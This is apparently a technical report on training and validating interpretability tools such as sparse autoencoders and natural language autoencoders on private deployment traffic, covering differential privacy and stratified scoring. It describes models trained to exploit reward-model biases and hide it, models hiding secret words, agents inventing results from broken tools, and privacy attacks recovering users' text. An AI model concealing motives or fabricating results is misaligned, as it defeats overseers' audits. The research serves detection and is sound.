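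These rules determine which conversations a study can include. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow training, after software had removed identifying information. They excluded Temporary Chats and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments. Training a dictionary on this sample would therefore expose it to no uploaded documents and few long agent runs.

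Even a sample of this size contains few examples of rare problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. To find more cases, OpenAI has used models to search permitted chats for places where the user's mood worsened. Chats with such places were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. A team could oversample these chats for training, but doubling the rate of a very rare problem still leaves few examples.

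Conversations flagged for safety review are a richer source of misuse examples. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks privacy policies, reports that Anthropic's January 2026 policy lets the company keep these conversations and train on them even if the user has opted out. However, flagged conversations include only the misuse that existing filters or reviewers notice, and a new interpretability tool is most useful for finding the misuse they miss.

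The main recent change for business customers is that Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise, according to *Covered Models*. Some eligible customers have a temporary exemption. Anthropic is also introducing a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. OpenAI still offers eligible API customers zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request.

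Permission to scan text for misuse doesn't include permission to train on it. Training a dictionary fits weights to customers' text, as training a language model does, so a cautious team would apply the same limits to both. If a team stores the text of agent runs and recomputes activations when it needs them, it can't repeat the analysis or train an improved dictionary on the same runs once the company deletes the text.

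### Aggregation without human readers

Many questions about traffic concern only how common something is, and software can answer them without showing anyone a conversation. Clio, Anthropic's system for this, first has a language model answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, while leaving out private details. It then groups similar answers and drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. One model describes each remaining group, and another removes any group whose description contains private information.

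Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Clio assigned 94% of about 19,000 synthetic chats with known topics to the right category. An audit of its output for 5,000 real conversations found no groups that contained private data. The published results exclude business customers.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions but received only categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the conversations, errors were hard to catch. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will report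 one even when there is none. A team that estimated the share of harmful requests this way would greatly overestimate it.

Anthropic's staff also reviewed the output before sharing it. They shared most of the categories describing misuse, but withheld or edited those that explained how users had got around safeguards, which made up less than 5% of categories in each study. The decision is reasonable, but outside researchers who want to build a jailbreak detector need that information.

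Clio's privacy protections depend on language models following instructions, and experts disagree about how well they work. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's output and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a more successful attack on a local copy of Clio, using planted chats designed to make the system reveal another user's information. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers recovered the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats, with almost no false answers. The attack worked less often when Clio analyzed more chats.

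Anthropic considers such attacks impractical because an outsider would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and most planted chats would not be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know the design. Sampling protects most people, since a 1% sample leaves out any given chat 99% of the time, but it guarantees nothing to the people whose chats are included.

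Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. It requires that the output be almost as likely without any one record as with it:

```
Pr[output in E | data with the record]
    ≤ e^ε · Pr[output in E | data without it] + δ
```

The same must hold when the two datasets are swapped. E is any set of possible outputs, ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.04 and negligible δ, adding a record can make an outcome at most about 4% more likely. This limit holds even if an attacker planted every other chat in the dataset.

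*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise when computing the centers of the groups and counting their members, and skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the group's description from the top keywords alone. This keeps private details out of the description, but the description will also miss a new kind of attack if no keyword fits it. The paper also describes ways to add keywords from private chats, but only words that enough conversations support.

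Google used Urania to analyze 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about making or editing images, with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports about 800 groups of conversations and how often each group involved features such as changing the background. The researchers did not look at any individual prompt or image.

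### Computing activations in place

Counts show which kinds of traffic are common, but not how well a dictionary reconstructs the activations they produce. To measure that, a team can run the dictionary on the servers that process the requests and export only totals. Google's probes on live Gemini traffic already read activations while the model runs. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI is building to detect misuse. It automatically examines related requests together, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

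The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) needs only four running totals for each stratum, or defined slice of traffic:

```
n      number of tokens
R      Σ ‖x − x̂‖²
Q      Σ ‖x‖²
s      Σ x

FVU = R / (Q − ‖s‖²/n)
```

Three of these are single numbers. The fourth, s, is a vector of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 16 KB, however many tokens the team measures. Together, the four give exactly the same FVU as storing every activation. Measuring the change in cross-entropy takes more compute because it requires a second pass through the model.

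If a stratum contains only one short message, its totals reveal a good deal about that message. A team should therefore set a minimum number of users per stratum or add noise to the totals.

A team could also train a dictionary this way, updating its weights with each batch and then deleting the text and activations. But the team couldn't rerun the training with another seed or look up the text that activated a latent. The finished weights would also leave the server and might contain traces of individual users.

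### Why activations are still personal data

Deleting the text and keeping only the activations protects users less than it seems to, because someone who has the model and the activations for every token of a message can often recover the message one token at a time. They append each token in the vocabulary in turn to the known system prompt, compute the resulting activations, and keep the token whose activations match the stored ones. Then they repeat this for the next position.

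With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, an attacker needs at most 64 million attempts to recover a 250-token message from its activations, which is fewer than the 400 million tokens used to train each dictionary in the refusal experiment. Shuffling the activations doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can search the whole collection for a match at each step.

Keeping only one activation in ten makes an attacker's search for the original text much harder, since they have to guess about ten tokens at once. But if they suspect that someone sent a particular sentence and know the rest of the conversation, they can still compute that sentence's activations and look for them in the data. Rounding the activations or adding noise makes matches less certain but also makes the data less useful for training.

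Interpretability tools can also reveal users' text when there is no attacker, because researchers read passages to label latents, and the passages for a rare latent may all come from one person. A team can label latents from public text instead, but a latent that fires only on private traffic will have no useful examples. The team could also show the passages only to a language model and release a label only if enough users contributed passages, but this would leave the rarest latents without labels.

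Activation verbalizers describe a model's activations in readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies them. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. With user traffic, the same kind of error could attribute an illness to someone who doesn't have it. Descriptions of private activations therefore need the same access controls as the conversations.

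### Differentially private training

Differential privacy can also limit what a trained dictionary or probe reveals about any one user. At each training step, the team picks a random group of users and computes a gradient g_u for each one, which gives the change in the weights that would best reduce the loss on that user's data. It then limits each gradient's length and adds noise:

```
clip        c_u = g_u · min(1, C / ‖g_u‖)
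add noise   g   = (Σ c_u + σ · C · z) / B
```

C is the maximum gradient length, B is the average number of users per step, and z is a vector of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. Even a user with 10,000 messages therefore contributes a gradient of length at most C to a step. The noise is proportional to C, so it is large enough to hide any one user's contribution.

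Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, and the team tracks the total. Suppose the team has a million users, picks about 1,000 per step, and trains for 10,000 steps with σ = 1, so each user takes part in about ten steps. With δ set to one in ten million, a standard calculation gives a total ε of about 1.2. This means that, apart from δ, one user's data can make any outcome at most about 3.3 times as likely.

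The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. This procedure treats everything a user wrote as one record. Urania treats each conversation as a record, so its protection is weaker for someone with many conversations. With a budget of 0.04 per conversation, one conversation can make an outcome at most about 4% more likely. For someone with 50 conversations, the budgets add up to 2, which raises the limit to more than seven times as likely. Treating each activation as a separate record would give people almost no protection, because a home address takes up several tokens and a user may mention it many times.

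The noise added for privacy is a much bigger problem for dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), than for probes, because its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe has about 4,096 weights, and an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 268 million. With the noise multiplier σ and the clipping norm C both set to 1, the noise at each step has a length of about 64 for the probe and 16,400 for the SAE, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 users add up to a length of at most 1,000. Averaging over many steps helps, but a probe is still easier to train privately. Each user's separate gradient also takes about 1.1 GB of memory for this SAE, at four bytes per number.

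### Why private training suppresses rare latents

With user-level privacy, whether a concept gets a latent depends on how many people use it, not just on how often it occurs. Suppose k of the million users write about a concept, and that whenever the team picks one of them, the whole clipped gradient pushes the same latent's decoder direction toward the concept. Each user takes part in about ten steps, so with C = 1 the pushes add up to a length of 10k. Over 10,000 steps, the noise in each of the direction's 4,096 numbers grows to about 100:

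```
total push from k users    10k
total length of noise      100 · √4,096 = 6,400
cosine similarity          10k / √((10k)² + 6,400²)
```

If ten people use the concept, the learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the true one. It takes about 630 people to reach 0.7, the threshold at which Paulo and Belrose counted two latents as the same. These estimates are close to the best case, because most of a user's gradient usually goes to other latents. If only a tenth went to this one, the team would need about 6,300 people.

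Better engineering can reduce the noise needed for a given privacy budget, but it cannot remove the conflict between protecting individuals and detecting rare behavior. If a dictionary would have a 1% chance of containing a latent for some attack without a particular user's data, the guarantee in this example limits the chance to about 3.3% with that data. The same limit that protects a patient with an unusual illness also hides the first person to try a new cyberattack. Minimum group sizes in Clio and Urania similarly limit what researchers can learn from counts.

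A team could exclude users under safety investigation from the guarantee, but it would have to trust that its filters had flagged the right people. It could also write its own examples of the rare behavior and train on those without privacy limits, though it couldn't do this for attacks that nobody has noticed. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff describing a similar approach to reducing unnecessary refusals. They used Clio to find relevant topics, then hired people to write data on them and generated more with models, without training on the actual conversations.

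### Setting weights or training on traffic

Many teams can avoid training on private text by training and scoring their tools on public and synthetic data. They can use real traffic only to estimate how common each stratum is, and weight the average score accordingly. At Clio's estimated rate, counting a million conversations would cost about $490.

Even a strict privacy budget has little effect on the counts for large strata. If a single count used the whole budget of 0.04, the added noise would typically be around 35 conversations, which is negligible for a stratum of 100,000 but about 70% of a stratum of 50. The strata also have to cover all traffic. Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped conversations whose purpose was unclear and groups with fewer than 50 conversations. That works for describing how people use a product, but a team that needs weights should put those conversations in an "other"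 stratum.

Combinations of properties are harder to count. According to *SHIP* (2026), most earlier private methods release separate counts for each property. If 10% of conversations use tools and 10% have long contexts, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. A team that wants a separate score for long agent runs has to count the conversations with both properties directly.

Weighting each stratum correctly doesn't fix differences within it. Public coding chats may be weighted correctly but contain none of a company's internal libraries or error messages. Training on the company's own traffic would fill that gap, but the team would need consent, secure storage and a plan for deletion. A dictionary trained on consumer chats would still not cover most business use.

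Measuring reconstruction error in place helps a team decide whether training on real traffic is worthwhile. If the FVU is 0.20 on public coding chats and 0.21 on real ones, training on real chats would probably improve reconstruction very little, although rare concepts could still be missing. If the FVU on real chats is 0.35, the public chats are a poor substitute. The team can't tell from these totals what the public chats lack, so it would have to ask some users for permission to read their conversations.

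## Tools that describe activations in words

A team could avoid much of the work of collecting real or realistic traffic if a tool trained on ordinary text also worked on conversations. Activation verbalizers are the most promising candidates because they are language models and, unlike dictionaries, can describe things that never came up in their training.

The best evidence comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on a corpus that was about 95% pretraining-like text, then used them on chats and agent transcripts while auditing Claude models.

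### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In an NLA, the verbalizer describes activations in words, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from.

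An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given a mid-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never received such an input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

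The main stage needs no summaries. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor R turns each description z into an estimate of h:

```
error(z) = ‖h − R(z)‖²
```

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions with the lowest errors. If three descriptions of the same activation have errors of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned in the warm start, because the two models could otherwise develop a code that people can't read.

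This stage raised explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, it took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs. Others have matched these scores on open models. For example, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports a rise from 53% to about 78%.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 60,000-token agent run would require generating about 30 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to read.

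### The reward-bias audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs could help uncover a hidden motive in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The variant's pretraining data included synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias favored recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the variant to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

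An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the variant. The agent succeeded only if its report showed that the variant had learned about the biases it was exploiting, rather than just listing odd behaviors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the variant's training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

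The team trained both the NLA and an SAE on generic text without the special documents. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model. In earlier audits of the same variant, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the variant's own data, including the special documents, and failed with an SAE trained without them. Those audits used a different agent, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but the SAE results agree.

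However, the NLA had an advantage over an SAE because its verbalizer started as a copy of the variant, which had already learned from the fictional study. The audit therefore shows that a verbalizer can work without special documents in its own training data if the model it was copied from has learned from them. This is still useful because a developer always has the model it wants to audit but may not know which documents to look for.

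Training a verbalizer from the misaligned model does not always work. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* trained another kind of verbalizer from two models that already had planted quirks, and the verbalizer rarely identified the quirks. Both the tools and the quirks differed from those in the Anthropic audit, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a latent for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Auditors looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the two-thirds layer for their general evaluations.

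Experiments on open models confirm that results depend on the layer. *Exploring generalization in NLA's* applied a verbalizer trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to all 28 layers. Explained variance was positive only from layer 10 to layer 25. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that had each been trained to hide a secret word. For six of them, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the word more often when it read an earlier layer. Giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once also helped with these six.

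### Applying a verbalizer to a changed model

Developers often finetune a model after someone has trained an NLA for it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models to finetuned versions of those models. Most of these were again trained to hide a secret word. The table gives the average change in explained variance for the secret-word models, on neutral prompts and on prompts about the secret-word game.

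| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

For Llama, the loss was about four times as large on prompts that brought out the new behavior as on neutral prompts. A team that validated the NLA only on neutral prompts would have missed most of the damage, which occurred on the inputs an auditor would care about most. Heavier training can make an NLA useless. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

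### False claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used pretraining-like text, such as an article on Korean historical records, to measure how often NLA descriptions invent details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. True claims were more likely to recur at neighboring tokens, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and check important findings with other methods.

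These rates may not hold for agent runs. A tool output can consist almost entirely of names, numbers and file paths, the kinds of detail that descriptions most often get wrong. But a run may repeat the same few facts many times, which could make them easier to describe. The web-text figures don't show which effect is larger.

Later studies found high rates of unsupported claims on open models too. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims made by the four released NLAs. These figures are not quite error rates, because a claim could be true of the model's internal state without being supported by the text. The descriptions were still informative enough that a judge reading only the description could pick the text's real continuation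 from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in the Claude NLAs. In either case, more training on the same objective doesn't make the claims more accurate. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which slows the increase in unsupported claims by rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations.

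### Why reconstruction cannot validate a description

If a verbalizer swapped the words "refuse" and "comply" in every description, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, reconstruction would be as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead readers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabeling of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it truthfully.

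*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by having Claude write false summaries for the warm start. After full training on Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained on normal summaries. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's share had also fallen during full training, from 21% after the warm start.

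Denamganaï also measured how useful the descriptions were on real conversations, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B and about 95 WildChat conversations for each. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then altered one or two claims to produce false versions. A judge model ranked the accounts using either the transcript or the NLA's description. The score is the judge's gain over its performance with mismatched evidence:

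```
gain = (score − score with mismatched evidence)
       / (perfect score − score with mismatched evidence)
```

For example, if the judge scored 50% with mismatched descriptions and 56% with the right ones, its gain would be 12%. The actual gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript. The descriptions worked much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they conveyed the topic but lost most of the details that separated a true account from a false one.

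A lack of chat data probably doesn't explain this result. The Claude NLAs trained on few chats, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave chat activations a weight of 50% in the main training stage for the open models. The released NLAs therefore trained on plenty of chats and still did poorly. An NLA trained without chats might have done worse, but Denamganaï did not test one.

In these tests, an auditor could have read the transcript instead. NLAs would be more valuable for facts about the model that no transcript contains. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation in both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. A team that already knows what to look for may therefore do better with a probe and labeled examples from the right setting.

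### Evidence from agent tasks

Bazzani and Mossing ran one of the few tests on agent tasks. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B entirely on web text, then gave the model 62 synthetic office tasks that it could not complete because a required tool was broken. They kept the runs in which the model reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions from these runs included phrases that suggested invented information, such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from runs without an invention included such phrases.

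Training on web text can therefore produce a verbalizer that detects some deception in agent runs. But results differed so much between training seeds that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLA designs. A team's own NLA may work less well than a published one, even with the same training data and method.

They also measured the accuracy of claims on 668 web documents and 332 WildChat conversations, but combined the results. If accuracy were 30 percentage points lower on conversations than on web text, the combined figure would be only about 10 points below the web figure. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a more detailed audit of the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, altered claims one at a time to test whether the reconstruction depended on them. Its 1,517 claims from that NLA came from web text.

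Longer training does not reliably improve the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score rose during the first 100 steps, but some then fell even as reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less useful for telling when a book was written. Adding 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the claims more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague.

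This last stage needs no human labels, so a team could run it on conversations and agent transcripts. However, the judge can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. The training neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's internal state, so it does not directly make them more accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to make reading long transcripts more efficient by averaging activations over a window of tokens. Wider windows made invented information easier to detect until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Wider windows also made the secret words harder to recover, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn. A team therefore needs examples with signals of different lengths to choose a window width.

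### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer specific questions, so they need training questions about properties that researchers can label. Karvonen and colleagues trained the original oracles on a question-answering dataset, seven yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task of predicting nearby text. Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the oracles.

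Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 in two stages, first on activations and then on a single set of questions. Rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. For example, asking why the assistant gave an answer could produce a different result from asking whether ethical concern was the reason. Some oracles first trained on millions of examples of predicting earlier text ignored the question and tried to reproduce that text instead.

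*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found a related problem in public oracles for Qwen3 models. On unfamiliar safety tasks, the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and prompting them for specifics produced made-up details. The oracles could have produced many of their apparent successes by decoding nearby text and paraphrasing it.

Representative training data is still worth having, even for a tool that generalizes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) used text generated by the model under study, a better conversational dataset, and activations from several layers and positions. Together, these changes modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and invented details.

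### Validation data a verbalizer still needs

Good generalization reduces the need for representative training data but makes representative validation data more important. A team can measure what a dictionary fails to reconstruct, but a verbalizer produces a fluent description of any activation, even one unlike any in its training data.

A team can still run the reconstructor on deployment traffic, which requires no labels and would reveal a failure as severe as the one on Qwen2.5-Coder. To learn whether the descriptions are true, the team has to check their claims against real conversations and agent runs, scoring themes, names and details separately. It should also include false accounts that closely resemble the true ones, because otherwise a description that gets only the topic right can look accurate.

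Testing claims about the model's internal state requires cases with a known answer. A team can plant a hidden goal, break a tool so that the model invents a result, or compare the model's answers with and without a hint. It should ask oracles each question in several wordings and report how much the answers vary. Every test should also include a judge that reads only the transcript, to show whether the activations add information.

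Estimating how often descriptions contain a serious error takes far less data than training. One description from each of 400 independent conversations is enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. If each description is 500 tokens long, the verbalizer would generate only 200,000 tokens. Many descriptions from the same few conversations would be less informative, because their errors are likely to be related.

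## Reporting faithfulness separately for each kind of traffic

A team can estimate a tool's average error rate from a few hundred conversations. But the average can look good while the tool fails on the part of the traffic that matters most to an auditor. To find such failures, the team has to divide the traffic into strata and score each one separately.

### How an average hides a weak stratum

The overall score is a weighted sum of the scores for the strata:

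```
overall score = Σ_s w_s · m_s
```

Here m_s is the score for stratum s, and w_s is that stratum's share of deployment tokens. The table gives an invented example.

| Stratum | Share of tokens | Loss recovered | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | 70% | 97% | 67.90 |
| Tool outputs | 25% | 95% | 23.75 |
| Tool calls | 4% | 80% | 3.20 |
| Template tokens | 1% | 60% | 0.60 |
| All tokens | 100% | | 95.45 |

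An overall score of about 95.5% is close to the Pile SAE's score on conversations in the refusal experiment. If the score for template tokens fell from 60% to zero, the overall score would still be 94.85%. A team that judges its SAEs by the average therefore has little reason to improve the score on these tokens, even though much of the information about refusal seems to pass through them.

The formula is exact for plain averages, such as the rise in cross-entropy. Loss recovered is a ratio, so its exact weights are each stratum's share of the total rise in cross-entropy from zeroing the activations. These weights match the token shares only if zeroing raises cross-entropy by the same average amount per token in every stratum.

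Pooling can distort explained variance more. As with the role word "assistant", a difference between the strata's mean activations inflates the total variance, so the same error is a smaller share of it. If two equally common strata each have a variance of 4 around their own mean and a squared error of 1, and their means are 6 apart, explained variance is 75% in each but 92% when pooled.

An average over directions can hide errors too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained. The researchers therefore also computed the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) with that direction removed. The median for this FVU was 2.1 times the ordinary one for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times for Qwen-Scope. Dropping the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme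 norms reduced the Qwen-Scope ratio to about 1.03. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the tokens excluded from it.

### What separate scores have revealed

Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that account for its behavior on a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) scores circuits by how much of the model's behavior they preserve when activations from a different prompt replace those outside the circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

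In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. A circuit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found using questions about the first object, scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the average would be 0.60, which is far from both scores. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt variants in this way, and each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. They counted a failure only if the drop in score exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

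An explanation that scores well on every stratum may still combine several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Rai and colleagues found that nearly all of the mixed-task circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of the single-task circuits, so it seems to be mostly a combination of those two.

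*Line of Sight* (2025) reports scores by token type for SAEs on a model that processes images and text. Loss recovered was comparable to that of SAEs for text-only models. On a question-answering test, substituting the SAE reconstructions at image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly, but substituting them at every token reduced it to near chance. The paper suggests this is likely because the SAEs were trained mostly on image captions and simple instructions, while the test used complex multiple-choice questions. Loss recovered could not reveal this problem because the team measured it on held-out data from a captioning dataset.

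This test also shows that "the score for a stratum" can mean two things. A team can substitute reconstructions everywhere and measure the damage to predictions made at the stratum's tokens. Or it can substitute them only at the stratum's tokens and measure the damage to all predictions. The second method is better for template tokens, because later tokens use the information stored there. But it takes an extra pass through the model for each stratum, and the results don't add up to the overall score.

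### Choosing strata

A property is worth using if the tool's accuracy might vary with it, or if an auditor would treat errors differently because of it.

| Property | Example strata | How to assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Token role | User text, reply, tool call, tool output, template | Chat template |
| Context length | Under 1,000 tokens, up to 10,000, up to 100,000, longer | Token position |
| Language | English, Japanese, mixed | Language detector |
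| Domain | Coding, health, law, other | Classifier |
| Tool type | Search, file access, code execution | Tool name |
| Suspected misuse | Flagged, not flagged | Safety filter |
| Product | Consumer chat, API, coding agent | Server logs |

Combining all of these properties produces too many strata. Six roles, four context lengths, ten languages and eight domains give 1,920 combinations, so a sample of 100,000 tokens would average about 52 tokens in each. A practical compromise is to combine token role with context length and report the other properties one at a time. The team can add combinations that its safety claim depends on, such as tool outputs in flagged coding runs.

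Even a fine stratum can contain inputs that a model processes differently. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for two groups of sentence patterns shared almost no connections, although the grammatical task was the same. Because nobody can test every phrasing, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. A stratum's score likewise applies only to phrasings similar to those in the sample.

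Rai and colleagues instead group examples by which connections matter most to the model's output. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether the circuits score differently. This could reveal groups that a team had not thought to define, but the team should score them on new data, since it may have selected a group because of noise.

### When the sample's shares are wrong

A random sample of traffic contains few tokens from rare strata, so a team should usually oversample them. If q_s is a stratum's share of the sample, each of its tokens has weight w_s/q_s in the overall score.

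Suppose the sample in the first example has equal numbers of tokens from all four strata. The unweighted average is 83%, well below the correct 95.45%. Reweighting counts each message token 2.8 times and each template token 0.04 times, which restores the correct average. The cost is some precision in the overall score:

```
equivalent sample size = n / Σ_s (w_s² / q_s)
```

If scores vary equally within each stratum, 100,000 tokens divided this way estimate the overall score about as precisely as 45,000 tokens drawn at random, but the sample has 25,000 template tokens instead of 1,000. This is a good trade for a safety audit, where the score on the weakest stratum matters more than a slightly more precise average.

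Each kind of traffic can be weighted by its share of tokens or of conversations, and the two can differ greatly. If 1% of conversations are agent runs of 60,000 tokens and the rest are chats of 2,000, the agent runs contain 23% of the tokens. The report should specify which share it uses and how the team estimated it, including any noise added for privacy.

If the sample has no tokens from a stratum, reweighting cannot help, and the team should list that stratum as unmeasured. Spreading its weight over the other strata would amount to assuming that the tool works as well on the missing stratum as on the others.

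### Standard errors that respect conversations

Tokens from the same conversation share a topic, a user and much of their context, so their scores tend to be similar. If a sample has n tokens, with m from each conversation, and the correlation between scores within a conversation is ρ, it is worth

```
n_independent = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)
```

independent tokens. The table uses a correlation of 0.05.

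| Sample | Tokens per conversation | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens from 200 conversations | 500 | 3,900 |
| 1,000,000 tokens from 200 conversations | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 tokens from 2,000 conversations | 50 | 29,000 |

Ignoring the correlation in the first sample would make the standard error about five times too small. Sampling ten times as many conversations reduces the true standard error far more than sampling ten times as many tokens from the same conversations, which barely changes it. Rare strata are especially vulnerable to this problem. If 4,000 tool-call tokens all come from ten agent runs, they provide only about as much information as 190 independent tokens.

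Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied clustered standard errors, which allow for such correlations, to tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so a team has to measure the effect on its own data. For a plain average, the clustered standard error is approximately

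```
SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )
```

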